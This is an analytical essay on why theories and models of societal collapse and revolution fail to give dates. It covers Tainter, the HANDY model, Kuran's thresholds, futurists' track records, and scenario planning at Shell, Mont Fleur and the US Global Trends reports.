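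Suppose that maintaining C units of complexity uses C units of resources and brings in 10√C. Going from 4 units of complexity to 9 uses 5 more units of resources and brings in 10 more. Going from 25 to 36 also brings in 10 more but uses 11 more, so the society ends up worse off. At 100 units, maintaining complexity uses as many resources as it brings in.

To date a society's collapse from this curve, a forecaster would need a unit of complexity, the shape of the curve for that society, and the society's present position and speed along it. Tainter offered none of these. He supported the theory with evidence such as the falling silver content of Roman coins, which he took as a sign that the empire could no longer pay for itself. Bardi and colleagues point out that Tainter never mentions the depletion of Rome's Spanish mines in his 1988 book, although it could also explain the shortage of silver.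 Even if Tainter was right about the coins, they were a poor guide to when the empire would collapse. Rome's standard silver coin was only a few per cent silver by about 270, but the western empire lasted another two centuries.

Bardi and colleagues turned the theory into a computer model with four stocks: resources, the economy, bureaucracy and pollution. Decline in the model is usually faster than growth. Depending on the settings, the bureaucracy either disappears before the economy, which they compare to the western Roman Empire, or outlasts it, which they compare to the eastern one. They did not try to measure any of the stocks in a real society, so the model can illustrate either outcome only after a historian knows which one occurred.

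In 1984, the historian Alexander Demandt listed about 210 theories of Rome's fall. Sabin Roman, in *Theories and Models* (2023), objects to theories that blame invasions, disasters, shortages or class conflict, because most societies had survived the same troubles before and had often responded by becoming more organised. If an empire survives nineteen invasions and falls after the twentieth, "invasion destroyed it" may be a true explanation, but anyone who had predicted collapse at every invasion would have been wrong nineteen times.

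A forecast can also be made without any explanation. The physicist J. Richard Gott assumed that a visitor usually sees a thing at a random moment in its life. The visit then has a 50 per cent chance of falling in the middle half of that life, which would leave the thing between one-third and three times its present age still to run. Gott saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, so by his rule it had a 50 per cent chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell after twenty. Gott published this only in 1993, after the Wall had fallen, so it is weak evidence for the rule, but the range was about as narrow as Todd's and required no knowledge of Germany.

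### HANDY and the missing calendar

HANDY (Human and Nature Dynamics) is a much smaller model than World3. Safa Motesharrei, Jorge Rivas and Eugenia Kalnay published it in 2014. It has four quantities: commoners, elites, nature and stored wealth. Only commoners work, and the two main equations are roughly

change in nature = regrowth − (extraction rate × commoners × nature)

change in wealth = (extraction rate × commoners × nature) − consumption

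Each member of the elite consumes several times as much as a commoner. In a society of 50 elites and 950 commoners, if each elite consumes 20 times as much as each commoner, the elites consume slightly more than half of the total. When wealth runs short, everyone consumes less, but commoners starve first because they start with less.

According to *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues, 2026), the original HANDY study found two kinds of collapse. In one, people exhaust nature. In the other, the elites consume so much that the commoners die out, leaving nobody to produce anything, and the society collapses even though nature can recover.

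*Revisiting the Human and Nature Dynamics model* (Grammaticos, Willox and Satsuma, 2019) reports that the study attracted so much criticism it had to carry a disclaimer from NASA. NASA said the researchers had worked independently, using tools developed for a separate NASA project.

Grammaticos and colleagues also built a version without social classes, which makes it easier to see why such models give no date. In its simplest form, x is population, y is renewable resources (1 at most), z is reserves, and each person uses a fixed amount γ:

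change in x = αz − βx

change in y = y(1 − y) − xy

change in z = x(y − γ)

Here α is how strongly reserves raise the birth rate, and β is how fast people die without reserves. If γ is above 1, reserves shrink even when nature is at its fullest, and the population dies out. If γ is between (α − β²)/(α + β) and 1, the population can settle at a steady level. If γ is lower, the steady state is unstable, and the population can swing between plenty and scarcity. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the lower limit is 0.5.

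A society with γ at 0.95 can therefore last indefinitely, while one at 1.05 will eventually collapse, and nobody can measure a real society's γ that precisely. Grammaticos and colleagues also scaled the model's time to the speed at which resources regrow, so it isn't in years.

Later versions of HANDY add more ways to avoid collapse. Some researchers found that allowing members of the elite to become commoners can sometimes prevent it. In the model by Badoual and colleagues, permanent damage to nature always leads to collapse, but if nature can recover, even late action often prevents extinction. The outcome then depends on what people decide, which the equations do not predict.

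Reproducing a past collapse is also weaker evidence for a model than it seems, because the historical account may be wrong. An earlier model by the economists James Brander and Scott Taylor attributed a population crash on Easter Island in the 1600s to overuse of resources. Badoual and colleagues report that recent research has shown that this crash never happened.

### Why detail is persuasive

Two events together can never be more likely than either one alone. People often judge the pair more likely when the extra event makes a better story, a mistake that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy.

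Their 1983 paper, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, describes a test on 115 participants at a forecasting congress in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events. Participants rated the combination more than three times as likely even though it required more to happen, presumably because an invasion offered a reason for the suspension.

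Each analyst saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. The first group may have estimated too low because it failed to think of a cause, in which case the detail helped the second group. Tversky and Kahneman also found that the fallacy became much less common when they asked people to count cases out of 100 instead of giving percentages. Still, at least one of the two groups of professional forecasters must have been wrong.

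Theories of collapse are full of such detail. Chang's had at least four steps: foreign competition ruins state firms, their debts ruin the banks, the unemployed join the protests, and the party loses control. If each step had an 80 per cent chance once the one before it had happened, all four together had a 41 per cent chance of happening. Each step makes the theory easier to believe because it explains how the next one could happen.

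That 41 per cent is only the chance of collapse by Chang's route, and the party could also have fallen another way. The Soviet Union, for example, broke up without the war Amalrik had predicted. A careful forecaster would first estimate the chance of collapse by any route, and then how much of that chance comes from the route they favour.

### Kuran's hidden thresholds

Even a forecaster with the right theory may lack the fact that decides the timing. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) argued that people who dislike their government hide it as long as the opposition looks weak, which he called preference falsification. In his model, people know that their own protest will hardly affect the outcome, so they weigh the rewards and punishments for their public position against the discomfort of lying. Protest becomes safer as more people join, so each person has a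 threshold, the share of the population that must already be protesting before that person will.

Kuran later gave an example with ten people, whose thresholds in per cent are

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

The first person protests whatever the others do, so 10 per cent of the group is protesting. The second will join only once 20 per cent are protesting, so the protest stops there. If a bad experience with an official lowers the second person's threshold to 10 per cent, that person joins, which raises the share to 20 per cent and brings in the third. The third raises it to 30 per cent and brings in the fourth, and this continues until 90 per cent are protesting and only the person with a threshold of 100 per cent stays at home.

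Before the change took effect, an observer would have seen one protester in either case. The average threshold fell only from 47 to 46. Even knowing the average would not help much. If everyone but the first protester had a threshold of 20, the average would be just 18, but the protest would still stop at 10 per cent.

Kuran cites cases in which revolutions surprised even the people with the most to gain from foreseeing them. Lenin told an audience in early 1917 that older people like himself would not live to see the great explosion in Russia. The CIA judged the Shah of Iran secure sixteen months before he fled. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the revolution from exile, privately doubted that it would succeed. In early 1990, about three-quarters of East Germans polled said their recent revolution had completely surprised them.

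Kuran also explains why revolutions look inevitable afterwards. Once a regime falls, people can safely talk about grievances they had hidden for years, and historians of any school can find causes among them.

Counting protesters is of limited help in predicting an uprising. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) describes Susanne Lohmann's analysis of the Leipzig protests of 1989, in which even a small demonstration can set off explosive growth if it is larger than people expected, so a forecaster would also have to know what people expected. Forecasters face a similar problem in the model of the Tunisian revolution in *The Arab Spring* (2012). A rise in the visibility of protest from 0.96 to 0.98 halves the shock needed to start a revolution, and the paper concludes that nobody can work out how large a shock is needed until one that large occurs.

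Kuran's example probably exaggerates how much depends on one person. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, gave the people in a similar model a small chance of acting against their own thresholds. This made the outcome more predictable, especially in large groups, because someone usually joined at the point where the protest would otherwise have stopped. But the same randomness could start a revolt in a group where protest had seemed stalled. Even in a country of millions, where the outcome is unlikely to depend on one person, forecasters still cannot observe how the thresholds are distributed.

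Slow decline may not produce a revolt. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) proposes that people compare their standard of living with what they are used to, and that only a sudden drop above a certain size makes revolt possible. It remains possible until people adjust, which takes four to nine years for a drop eight times the minimum size. In this theory, a series of small losses never makes revolt possible, however large the total. If the theory is right, anyone who predicts revolts by adding up decades of decline will repeatedly predict ones that don't happen.

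### The 1995 debate on prediction

In 1995 the *American Journal of Sociology* published a debate on whether social scientists can predict revolutions. *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (Kuran, 1995) argued that revolutions will keep surprising them because people will keep hiding what they think. Randall Collins argued that prediction is possible with the right theory and accurate data, and offered his Soviet forecast as proof. Charles Tilly, a sociologist who studied revolutions, rejected the search for one general model. He thought that revolutions combine common causes in different ways, and that scholars should explain how those causes work.

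Goldstone sided with Collins in the same year, arguing that scholars could and should have foreseen the revolutions of 1989 from the three pressures in his theory. In *De la question de l'imprévisibilité des révolutions* ("On the Question of the Unpredictability of Revolutions"), Chazel (2003) accepts that a country with all three pressures is closer to revolution. But he thinks too much remains uncertain, especially whether people will mobilise, and concludes that sociologists should explain revolutions without trying to predict them.

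Kuran is right that the date of a collapse is hard to predict, and Collins is right that the risk can be estimated, although his forecast is a poor example because its date was wrong. The Task Force's model supports both claims. It identified countries at much higher risk without any information about private opinions, but most of its alarms were false, as one would expect if the timing depended on factors missing from its data.

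Chazel goes too far. If an explanation never has to predict anything, not even which of two countries is at greater risk, little distinguishes it from the other 209 theories about Rome. Tilly's caution is more useful because it gives a reason to doubt that a theory which worked for the Soviet Union will work for China.

Kuran's thesis also has a weakness, which is that every surprise seems to confirm it. Evidence against it would be researchers repeatedly forecasting revolutions correctly to within a few months. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) takes a small step towards such forecasts by estimating the hidden strength of regimes from the frequency and success rate of coup attempts. The thesis also applies best to governments that people are afraid to criticise, and hidden opinions do not explain why von Foerster's population equation failed.

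### Luu's review of futurists

The programmer Dan Luu compared forecasters by method, checking old predictions, mostly about technology, by people on Wikipedia's list of futurists. Every futurist whose record he could judge did badly. Luu found that the inventor Ray Kurzweil was right on 7 per cent of a list of predictions that others had reported as 86 per cent correct. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3 per cent right and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10 per cent.

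The least accurate futurists tended to apply one or two big ideas to every subject, and they did not study their past mistakes. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would be rising by more than a year annually within a decade. The real increase was about 0.3 years annually worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. By 2016, Kurzweil had moved the date for reaching more than a year annually to 2029, 18 years later than first predicted.

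For contrast, Luu looked at people he remembered as good forecasters. Steve Yegge, an engineer who had worked at Amazon and Google, got 50 per cent of his predictions right. Microsoft's former leaders described the future of computing very well, though too vaguely to score. Luu credits their deep knowledge of the subject and extensive inside information. The economist Bryan Caplan got 100 per cent, mostly by making very cautious predictions and betting against people who had made rash ones.

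Luu admits that choosing the good forecasters from memory could bias the comparison. The percentages also depend on how hard the predictions were, so Caplan's 100 per cent does not mean he is twice as skilled as Yegge. The findings about big ideas and past mistakes are more convincing because they agree with Tetlock's research on hedgehogs and foxes, which used very different data.

The finding about deep knowledge applies less well to politics, where Tetlock's specialists had no advantage in forecasting. Microsoft's leaders could see their industry's plans and carry some of them out, but nobody has that kind of access to the causes of a revolution.

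### Preparing without a date

A defender of these theories can reply that a theory can be useful without predicting when a society will collapse. Engineers strengthen buildings against earthquakes without knowing when one will come, and a government could likewise use a theory of collapse to decide what to strengthen.

This is a good argument, but it requires at least a rough estimate of the risk. Suppose a grain reserve costs $10 million a year and would prevent $1 billion of damage in a collapse. The reserve is worth the money if the yearly risk of collapse is above 1 per cent, even if no one can predict the date. Engineers can estimate the yearly risk of an earthquake from records of past ones. Tainter's theory and HANDY do not provide such an estimate for collapse, so a government would have to get one from base rates or a statistical model.

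The theory also has to be right about the cause, because different theories imply different precautions. In HANDY, saving resources does not help if the elites are starving the workforce. In World3, more technology helps, but by Tainter's reasoning, another layer of experts and equipment could add to the problem. Acting on a wrong theory can do harm. *Famine 1975!* recommended that the United States stop sending food to India, shortly before India's harvests improved.

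Precautions that would help under several theories are easier to justify. A grain reserve is useful after a drought, a war or a financial crisis, and it also helps in an ordinary bad harvest, even if no collapse comes.

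## Scenario planning as an alternative to prediction

Scenario planning is a method of finding precautions that would work in several futures, without predicting which one will occur. Companies and governments have used it since the 1960s. Its most famous success was at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, whose planners warned of an oil crisis before one began in October 1973.

### How the method works

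Planners start with a decision, because readers can't act on a scenario that has no bearing on one. They then list the forces that could affect the result. For an aid agency choosing where to store food for a fragile country over the next ten years, these forces include population growth, harvests, the strength of the government and relations with the neighbouring country.

Next, the planners separate what is fixed from what is uncertain. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, compares the fixed part to heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Once the rain has fallen, high water is sure to reach the cities downstream within days. For the aid agency, the number of adults ten years from now is nearly fixed, because almost all of them are already alive. The planners don't know whether the country will hold together or whether its border will stay open.

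Two uncertainties with two outcomes each give four scenarios, and most planners use two to four. They write a story of how each scenario could develop from the present, then test the options against every scenario. The table shows how many people, in thousands, the agency could feed.

| Option | Holds together, border open | Holds together, border closed | Splits, border open | Splits, border closed | Largest shortfall |
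|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One store in the capital | 500 | 500 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| One store across the border | 400 | 50 | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| Small stores in four provinces | 350 | 350 | 250 | 250 | 150 |

The last column shows how far each option can fall below the best option in the same scenario. The provincial stores are best in only one scenario, but they are never far below the best option. Finally, the agency chooses signs to watch, such as soldiers going unpaid, and decides in advance what it will do if it sees them.

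The agency can do all this without estimating any probabilities, which is the method's main attraction, but the probabilities still matter. On average, the store in the capital feeds more people unless the chance of a split is above 50 per cent. If the chance is 20 per cent, the provincial stores feed 90,000 fewer people on average, in return for protection against the worst outcomes. That may be a good trade, but the agency can't know how many fewer people it would feed on average until somebody estimates the chance of a split.

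### From Herman Kahn to Pierre Wack

In the late 1940s, Herman Kahn, an analyst at the defence research organisation RAND Corporation, began telling short stories about how hostile countries might use nuclear weapons. The screenwriter Leo Rosten suggested calling them scenarios, according to *The man who saw the future* in strategy+business. Kahn left RAND in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute to sell its methods to companies. *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (Turnbull, 2022) describes Shell as an early client.

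Shell's own planning system looked six years ahead and assumed that the oil business would keep growing as before. In 1967 some of its planners joined an exercise at the Hudson Institute that looked ahead to 2000. In *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), the historian Jenny Andersson describes the two main futures the exercise produced. One was a world of free trade and steady growth, which Shell renamed the "Belle Epoque". In the other, the "world of internal contradictions", governments took control of energy and the big oil companies declined.

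Pierre Wack, the head of planning at Shell's French company, first tried the method on France. He combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and whether France would open its oil market, to get four scenarios. They didn't help, because each suggested an obvious strategy and the strategies conflicted. In 1971 he moved to Shell's London office, where his team showed the company's top managers four more scenarios, with the same result.

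Wack concluded that combining obvious uncertainties was only a first step. Planners then had to study the uncertainties until they found that some outcomes were impossible and others almost inevitable. This made scenario planning much closer to forecasting than people usually assume.

### Shell before the 1973 oil shock

Wack's team studied what each oil-producing country wanted. Saudi Arabia had huge reserves but would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had good reason to leave oil in the ground. Indonesia had a large population and needed the money but had much less oil. No country had both the oil and the motive to keep raising production as fast as consumers wanted.

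In September 1972 Shell's planners presented six scenarios in two groups. In the first group, the oil supply was disrupted in 1975, when producers were due to renegotiate their terms with the companies. In the second, there was enough oil. The planners designed the second group to show managers how unlikely their assumptions were. One of its scenarios needed three "miracles": large discoveries in every oil region, producers willing to pump as much as consumers wanted, and no war or accident to interrupt supply. Shell's exploration staff gave each region about a 30 per cent chance of yielding enough. If there were four regions with independent chances, the probability that all four would yield enough was less than 1 per cent.

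War broke out in the Middle East in October 1973, and Arab producers stopped selling oil to countries that supported Israel. According to Shell's history of its scenarios (2013), the price of crude rose within weeks from around $2.50 a barrel to $11.

Later accounts make the warning sound more exact than it was. The 2003 strategy+business article says the planners warned that oil could reach $10. Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, cites the original planning books in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022). A study from January 1971 included no price above $2.75 by 1975. The scenario book of January 1973 included higher prices, but even its "Energy Crisis" scenario had a price of only $6.15.

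The documents show that Shell's planners correctly expected producers to restrict supply for political reasons. They expected this about two years later than it happened, and the highest price they considered was little more than half the actual price. Still, a manager who had tested a new refinery against $6.15 was much better prepared than one who had assumed $2.75.

The method's most famous success was largely a forecast, and it was accurate except for the date and price. By 1973 Wack's team treated the crisis as certain. Wack writes that they did not know when it would come or how high prices would go, "but we knew it would happen". They kept two "phantom" scenarios, in which the crisis came five or fifteen years later, only to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early.

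It is harder to say how much the warning helped. Wack admits that in the months after the 1972 presentation, no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres were really acting on it. Shell claims that the scenarios brought gains "running into the billions of dollars" by leading it to sell refineries or not replace them, but this is its own estimate, and nobody knows what its managers would have done without the scenarios. The historian Bretton Fosbrook doubts that they changed Shell's operations much, but Turnbull finds evidence in Wack's papers that they had some influence. Other oil companies were also warning governments of shortages.

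The scenarios' influence also cost Shell money. In one of the 1971 scenarios, coal and nuclear power took a larger share of the energy market, and Jefferson links this work to Shell's 1973 purchase of half of Gulf General Atomics, a nuclear reactor business. Shell gave up its share in 1981 after concluding that the reactor could not be built at a profit. A fair account of the scenarios' value would subtract this loss from the gains on refineries.

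### Shell's scenarios for the Soviet Union

In its 2013 history, Shell says its scenarios helped it "to anticipate, adapt and respond to" the decline and collapse of the Soviet Union. The strategy+business article lists the collapse among the events Shell had warned about in its scenarios. In 2020, E&E News' *An oil giant predicted future warming — but missed the virus* said the planners were widely credited with foreseeing it. All three accounts were written long after the collapse in 1991.

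The best-known version of the story comes from Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario team in the 1980s and described the work in *The Art of the Long View* (1991). Shell was considering a very expensive investment in Troll, a Norwegian gas field. Because Western governments wanted to limit Europe's dependence on Soviet gas, Norwegian gas had a protected market as long as the Cold War lasted. In a scenario called "The Greening of Russia", economic trouble pushed Soviet leaders to open the country, and Norwegian gas lost that protection. The planners named the rise of Mikhail Gorbachev as a sign to watch for.

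If Schwartz's account is accurate, this was a good scenario. It was about a real decision, gave a cause and included a sign that later appeared. But it described a Soviet Union that reforms and opens up, not one that breaks into fifteen states.

Little evidence from the time supports the larger claim that Shell's planners foresaw the Soviet collapse. Jefferson's history covers Shell's scenario books up to 1990 and doesn't mention a collapse, but it concentrates on energy, so the omission proves little. Shell's *Challenge and Response* (1989) compared two scenarios, "Sustainable World" and "Global Mercantilism", which differed mainly in whether environmental or economic concerns came first. In 2002 "Greening of Russia" was still among the titles painted on the walls of a banquet room at Shell's London headquarters. This supports Schwartz's memory of the name, but it doesn't show that the planners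 foresaw the collapse.

Vecchiato, who studied Shell's later scenarios for Russia, argues that scenarios can help even when they miss the important events. Shell's scenarios did not predict changes in the Russian energy market, but its managers noticed them and reacted faster than foreign competitors. In 2009 Shell became the first foreign company to produce and export gas from Russia. Shell lost this advantage after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when it left the project and wrote off several billion dollars on its Russian business.

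### Mont Fleur and the end of apartheid

In South Africa, scenario planners tried to influence the future as well as prepare for it. Pierre Wack had advised the mining company Anglo American after leaving Shell. One of its executives, Clem Sunter, published a bestseller in 1987 that described two possible futures for white South Africans. On the "low road" they fought to keep apartheid, and on the "high road" they accepted a multiracial society and the economy grew.

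The better-known exercise took place in 1991–92, between Nelson Mandela's release from prison and the first election in which all races could vote. Two professors at the University of the Western Cape, Pieter le Roux and Vincent Maphai, wanted future leaders to discuss how the country might change. Adam Kahane, who led the exercise, recalls in a book published by Berrett-Koehler that he was working in Shell's scenario department when le Roux asked him to run the meetings.

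Twenty-two politicians, activists, academics and businesspeople met for three workshops, each lasting three days, at the Mont Fleur conference centre near Cape Town. Reos Partners' *Mont Fleur Scenarios* (2005) describes the four futures they agreed on for the years 1992 to 2002:

- in Ostrich, the white government avoids a negotiated settlement and continues to rule without representing the majority;
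- in Lame Duck, there is a settlement, but the new government is too weak and divided to act;
- in Icarus, a popular new government spends far more than it can afford and the economy crashes;
- in Flight of the Flamingos, the government follows policies it can sustain, and growth and democracy include everyone.

The participants published the four scenarios in a national newspaper, made a half-hour video and presented the scenarios to more than fifty groups. Three of the scenarios were warnings, and the fourth described the future they wanted. They never claimed that the four were equally likely.

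South Africa reached a settlement, held its election in April 1994 and then kept government spending under control. Reos Partners, Kahane's consulting firm, suggests that the exercise contributed to this. It reports that President F. W. de Klerk said "I am not an Ostrich" after hearing about the work, and that at least one party reconsidered its approach to the negotiations. Several influential left-wing economists had helped write the warning against overspending, which probably made it more persuasive to the left.

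The Mont Fleur exercise may well have helped, but it was one of dozens of forums that brought political opponents together in those years. The new government also had other reasons to be careful with money, such as the need to reassure investors. There was no similar country without such an exercise to compare South Africa with.

None of the four scenarios was about AIDS, which did more damage in South Africa than almost anything they described. Life expectancy fell from about 63 years in the early 1990s to about 54 in 2005. The participants had chosen futures that depended on the negotiations. This made the scenarios useful to negotiators but left out a danger that no settlement could have removed.

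### Global Trends

The US National Intelligence Council, which prepares the intelligence agencies' joint estimates, began publishing its *Global Trends* reports in 1997. A new edition appeared every four or five years and covered the following fifteen to twenty. Most editions combined ordinary forecasts of population, technology and power with a few fictional scenarios.

Some of the fictional scenarios came close to later events. In the 2004 edition, a movement proclaimed a new caliphate. Islamic State did so in 2014, but its caliphate was a brutal territorial state, while the fictional one drew its strength mainly from religious appeal across borders. The 2008 edition described a new respiratory disease that might start where people and animals live close together, such as in parts of China. In the 2017 edition, a pandemic in 2023 sharply reduced travel and slowed trade. In *How Tulsi Gabbard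 Is Censoring the Future*, the former intelligence officer Paul Pillar credits the series with anticipating pandemics and greater migration.

The pandemic warnings were useful, but they required less foresight than it seems. There were three influenza pandemics in the twentieth century, so the chance of one starting in any given year was about 3 per cent. At that rate, the chance of at least one between 2008 and 2025 was about 40 per cent. The reports' descriptions of the effects on travel and trade deserve more credit, because governments could have used them to prepare.

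Scenario work did less well on war between states. In spring 2008 the Long Term Strategy Group, a consultancy, held three workshops for the council's next edition. The group's *2025 Security Environment* describes a baseline future in which such wars keep becoming rarer and less important. Russia invaded Georgia that August, and in 2022 it began a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The baseline projected existing trends, and the council had not adopted it as its own view, but it would have been a poor guide for anyone planning European defence.

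The council's gloomier 2017 edition said that America's unipolar moment was over and that the rules-based international order built after 1945 "may be fading too", as quoted in Intelligence Community News' *National Intelligence Council releases Global Trends report*. Many people would now agree with the second claim, but it can't be scored because it has no date and "may" would have been true even if the order had survived intact.

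In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, closed the group that wrote the reports and stopped an edition already in draft. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* reports her office's claim that the draft broke professional standards to promote a political agenda. It also reports that former officials told *The New York Times* that the report's treatment of climate change was an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. *Global Trends 2040*, published in March 2021, was the last edition before the closure. The closure came in the target year of the 2008 edition, and the government lost the people best placed to check the old reports.

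### How imagining a future makes it seem likelier

The histories of Shell, Mont Fleur and Global Trends cannot show whether scenarios improve judgement, because nobody knows what the same people would have thought without them. Experiments can test this, and Philip Tetlock ran some of the first with real experts. He describes them in *Expert Political Judgment*, which also found that foxes forecast better than hedgehogs.

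Tetlock asked experts how likely various futures were for Canada, where Quebec might secede, and for Japan. Some answered without preparation. Others first divided the broad possibilities into more specific scenarios and imagined how each might come about. This exercise led the experts to rate more of the futures as likely, including futures that excluded one another. When Tetlock added up the probabilities, the total was well over 1, which is impossible when only one of the futures can happen.

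For example, someone might think there is an 80 per cent chance that Canada will stay together for the next ten years and a 20 per cent chance that it will break up. A planner might then ask them about six separate stories.

| Outcome | Story | Chance when judged separately |
|---|---|---|
| Stays together | much as now | 50% |
| Stays together | as a looser federation | 25% |
| Stays together | with a stronger centre | 15% |
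| Breaks up | Quebec leaves after a referendum | 15% |
| Breaks up | Quebec leaves after constitutional talks fail | 10% |
| Breaks up | a western province leaves | 5% |
| Total | | 120% |

Each of the six answers looks reasonable, but the chance of a break-up has risen from 20 to 30 per cent although the person has learned nothing new about Canada. If Canada stays together, this raises the Brier score from 0.04 to 0.09. Scaling the answers down to add up to 100 per cent removes only half of this increase, leaving the chance of a break-up at 25 per cent. The side with more stories still gains, so if the planner had told stories only about the break-up and left "stays together" at 80 per cent, the chance of a break-up after scaling would be 27 per cent.

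Psychologists have found the same effect with simpler questions. In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students about causes of death in the United States. Students who judged natural causes as a whole attributed an average of 58 per cent of deaths to them. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73 per cent. As in the conjunction fallacy, detail makes an event easier to imagine and so seem more likely.

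The effect in Tetlock's experiments was strongest for foxes. They were good at imagining how different futures could happen, so they came to believe in too many of them, and their forecasts got worse. Hedgehogs hardly changed their minds. This suggests that scenario planning does least for the people who most need to consider other possibilities.

A defender of scenario planning can reasonably object that experts often start with probabilities that are too low because they have not thought of all the ways something could happen. Most specialists underestimated the chance of a Soviet collapse, and scenarios might have helped them. But if the probabilities add up to more than 100 per cent, at least some of them must be too high, and the exercise does not show which.

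### Studies in favour of scenarios

Other experiments have had more encouraging results. Most of them measured confidence or choices instead of the accuracy of forecasts.

In research published in 1993, Paul Schoemaker asked business students for ranges that they thought very likely to contain an uncertain quantity. Their ranges became wider when they worked with scenarios. Wider ranges are usually an improvement, because people tend to be overconfident. In many studies, ranges that people were 90 per cent sure contained the true answer did so only about half the time.

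In an experiment published in 2013, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf tested about 250 management students for framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are presented as a gain or as a loss. Students who had worked through scenario planning were less affected by the wording.

In the most realistic of these studies, published in 2015, Shardul Phadnis and three colleagues asked freight and transport experts in the United States to judge long-term infrastructure investments before and after using scenarios. The experts' confidence did not fall overall. They favoured an investment more if it did well in the scenario they had just studied, and less if it did badly. After considering several scenarios, they also preferred more flexible investments.

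These results are compatible with Tetlock's. Imagining several futures can widen a range that was too narrow, but it can also lead people to overestimate the probability of a dramatic change. Which effect matters more depends on the decision. An engineer choosing the height of a flood wall may benefit from a wider range, while an embassy deciding whether to evacuate needs an accurate probability. The freight experts' preference for flexibility is probably the best evidence for the method, since scenario planners usually recommend keeping options open. But flexibility costs money, and the study did not test whether it was worth the cost, which would have taken twenty years. The finding that a single scenario can sway experts is also a concern, because whoever chooses the scenario can influence the decision.

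### Tying scenarios to scored questions

In their 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article "A Better Crystal Ball", Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed combining scenarios with forecasting. Scenarios cover the distant future but give no probabilities, while the probabilities from forecasting tournaments are accurate only for the next year or so. Scoblic and Tetlock suggested that planners write several scenarios and then, for each one, a cluster of short-range questions whose answers would show whether the world was moving towards it. Forecasters would give probabilities for these questions, and planners would score the forecasts once the answers were known.

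For example, suppose the aid agency thinks the country has a 20 per cent chance of splitting, and asks forecasters whether the army's pay will be three months late by next June. The agency estimates that the chance of late pay is 60 per cent if the country is heading for a split and 15 per cent if it is not. Late pay would therefore multiply the odds of a split by four and raise its probability to 50 per cent, the point at which the provincial stores become as good as the one in the capital. If the pay arrives on time, the probability falls to about 11 per cent.

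A second sign of the same strength, such as a province refusing to send its taxes to the capital, would raise the probability from 50 to 80 per cent if the two signs were independent. If both came from the same budget crisis, the second would add much less. The forecasts can also help before June. If forecasters raise their estimate of the chance of late pay from 20 to 70 per cent in a month, the agency has a reason to start building stores in the provinces.

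Under the proposal, planners have to say what would count as evidence for each scenario, and they learn which forecasters to trust on the short-range questions. They don't learn whether they have linked the questions to the scenarios correctly. In the example, the figures of 60 and 15 per cent are guesses, and the agency could misunderstand what late pay meant even if forecasters answered every question about army pay correctly.

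Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology tried a similar approach in 2020 on a public forecasting site called Foretell. Its researchers started with broad scenarios, such as worsening relations between the US military and technology companies, and broke them down into trends that forecasters could predict. The project later moved to the University of Maryland and then to RAND. It showed that people can turn scenarios into forecasting questions and answer them, but it was not a controlled test of whether this improves decisions.

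The hardest part is finding questions whose answers would favour one scenario over another, a problem the Forecasting Research Institute also had in its tournament on global catastrophe. The institute has since asked experts on AI risk to choose questions by how much the answers would change their minds. Participants expected to learn more from these than from typical questions on forecasting sites. This is promising, but it measures only how much they expected to learn.

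### Whether a method that predicts nothing can fail

Critics say that scenario planners can never be wrong, because if a report describes growth, stagnation and collapse, one of them is almost certain to resemble what happens. In *Writing Russia's Future*, Bacon examined thirteen sets of scenarios for Russia published between 1993 and 2011. Nearly all of them included some version of the same four futures, in which Russia continues as it is, becomes a modern democracy, returns to authoritarian rule, or breaks up into regions. Russia has since become much more authoritarian, but almost every set included that possibility, so the outcome does not show which analysts understood the country best. The resolution of their scenarios cannot be measured without probabilities.

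Edwin Bacon points out that scenario planning became popular after the Soviet collapse embarrassed experts, and that it protects their reputations. He wants scholars to go back to describing the one future they think most likely. His best example is the British journalist Bernard Levin, who wrote in 1977 that officials who seemed loyal would rise through the Communist Party and bring about a revolution without firing a shot. For neatness, Levin suggested the date 14 July 1989. Bacon acknowledges that there was a little bloodshed, and that with so many predictions about the Soviet Union, some were bound to be right.

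Defenders reply that critics judge scenarios by the wrong standard. In Harvard Business Review (2013), the former Shell planners Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers wrote that the company's scenario planning "has never really been about predicting the future". On this view, a scenario that doesn't come true is still useful if it helps people notice problems sooner and make better choices.

Defenders of scenario planning can fairly reply that scenarios are not forecasts, but then they can't also count the oil shock and the Soviet collapse as successful predictions. If they do count such successes, they must also count the misses. Shell's 2013 history says that its scenarios were never forecasts, yet it lists the events they helped the company to anticipate.

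The reply also sets a standard that the method can fail to meet. The future may fall outside every scenario, as the 1973 oil price did. Managers may ignore the work, as about two-thirds of Shell's decision centres did at first. Or they may act on it and lose money, as Shell did with nuclear reactors. An organisation can check for these failures if it records, before the outcome is known, which decisions the scenarios changed and what it would otherwise have done. It can also test its scenarios without treating any of them as a prediction, by stating how often it expects reality to fall outside their range. If planners expect that to happen one time in ten and it happens five times in ten, their scenarios are too narrow.
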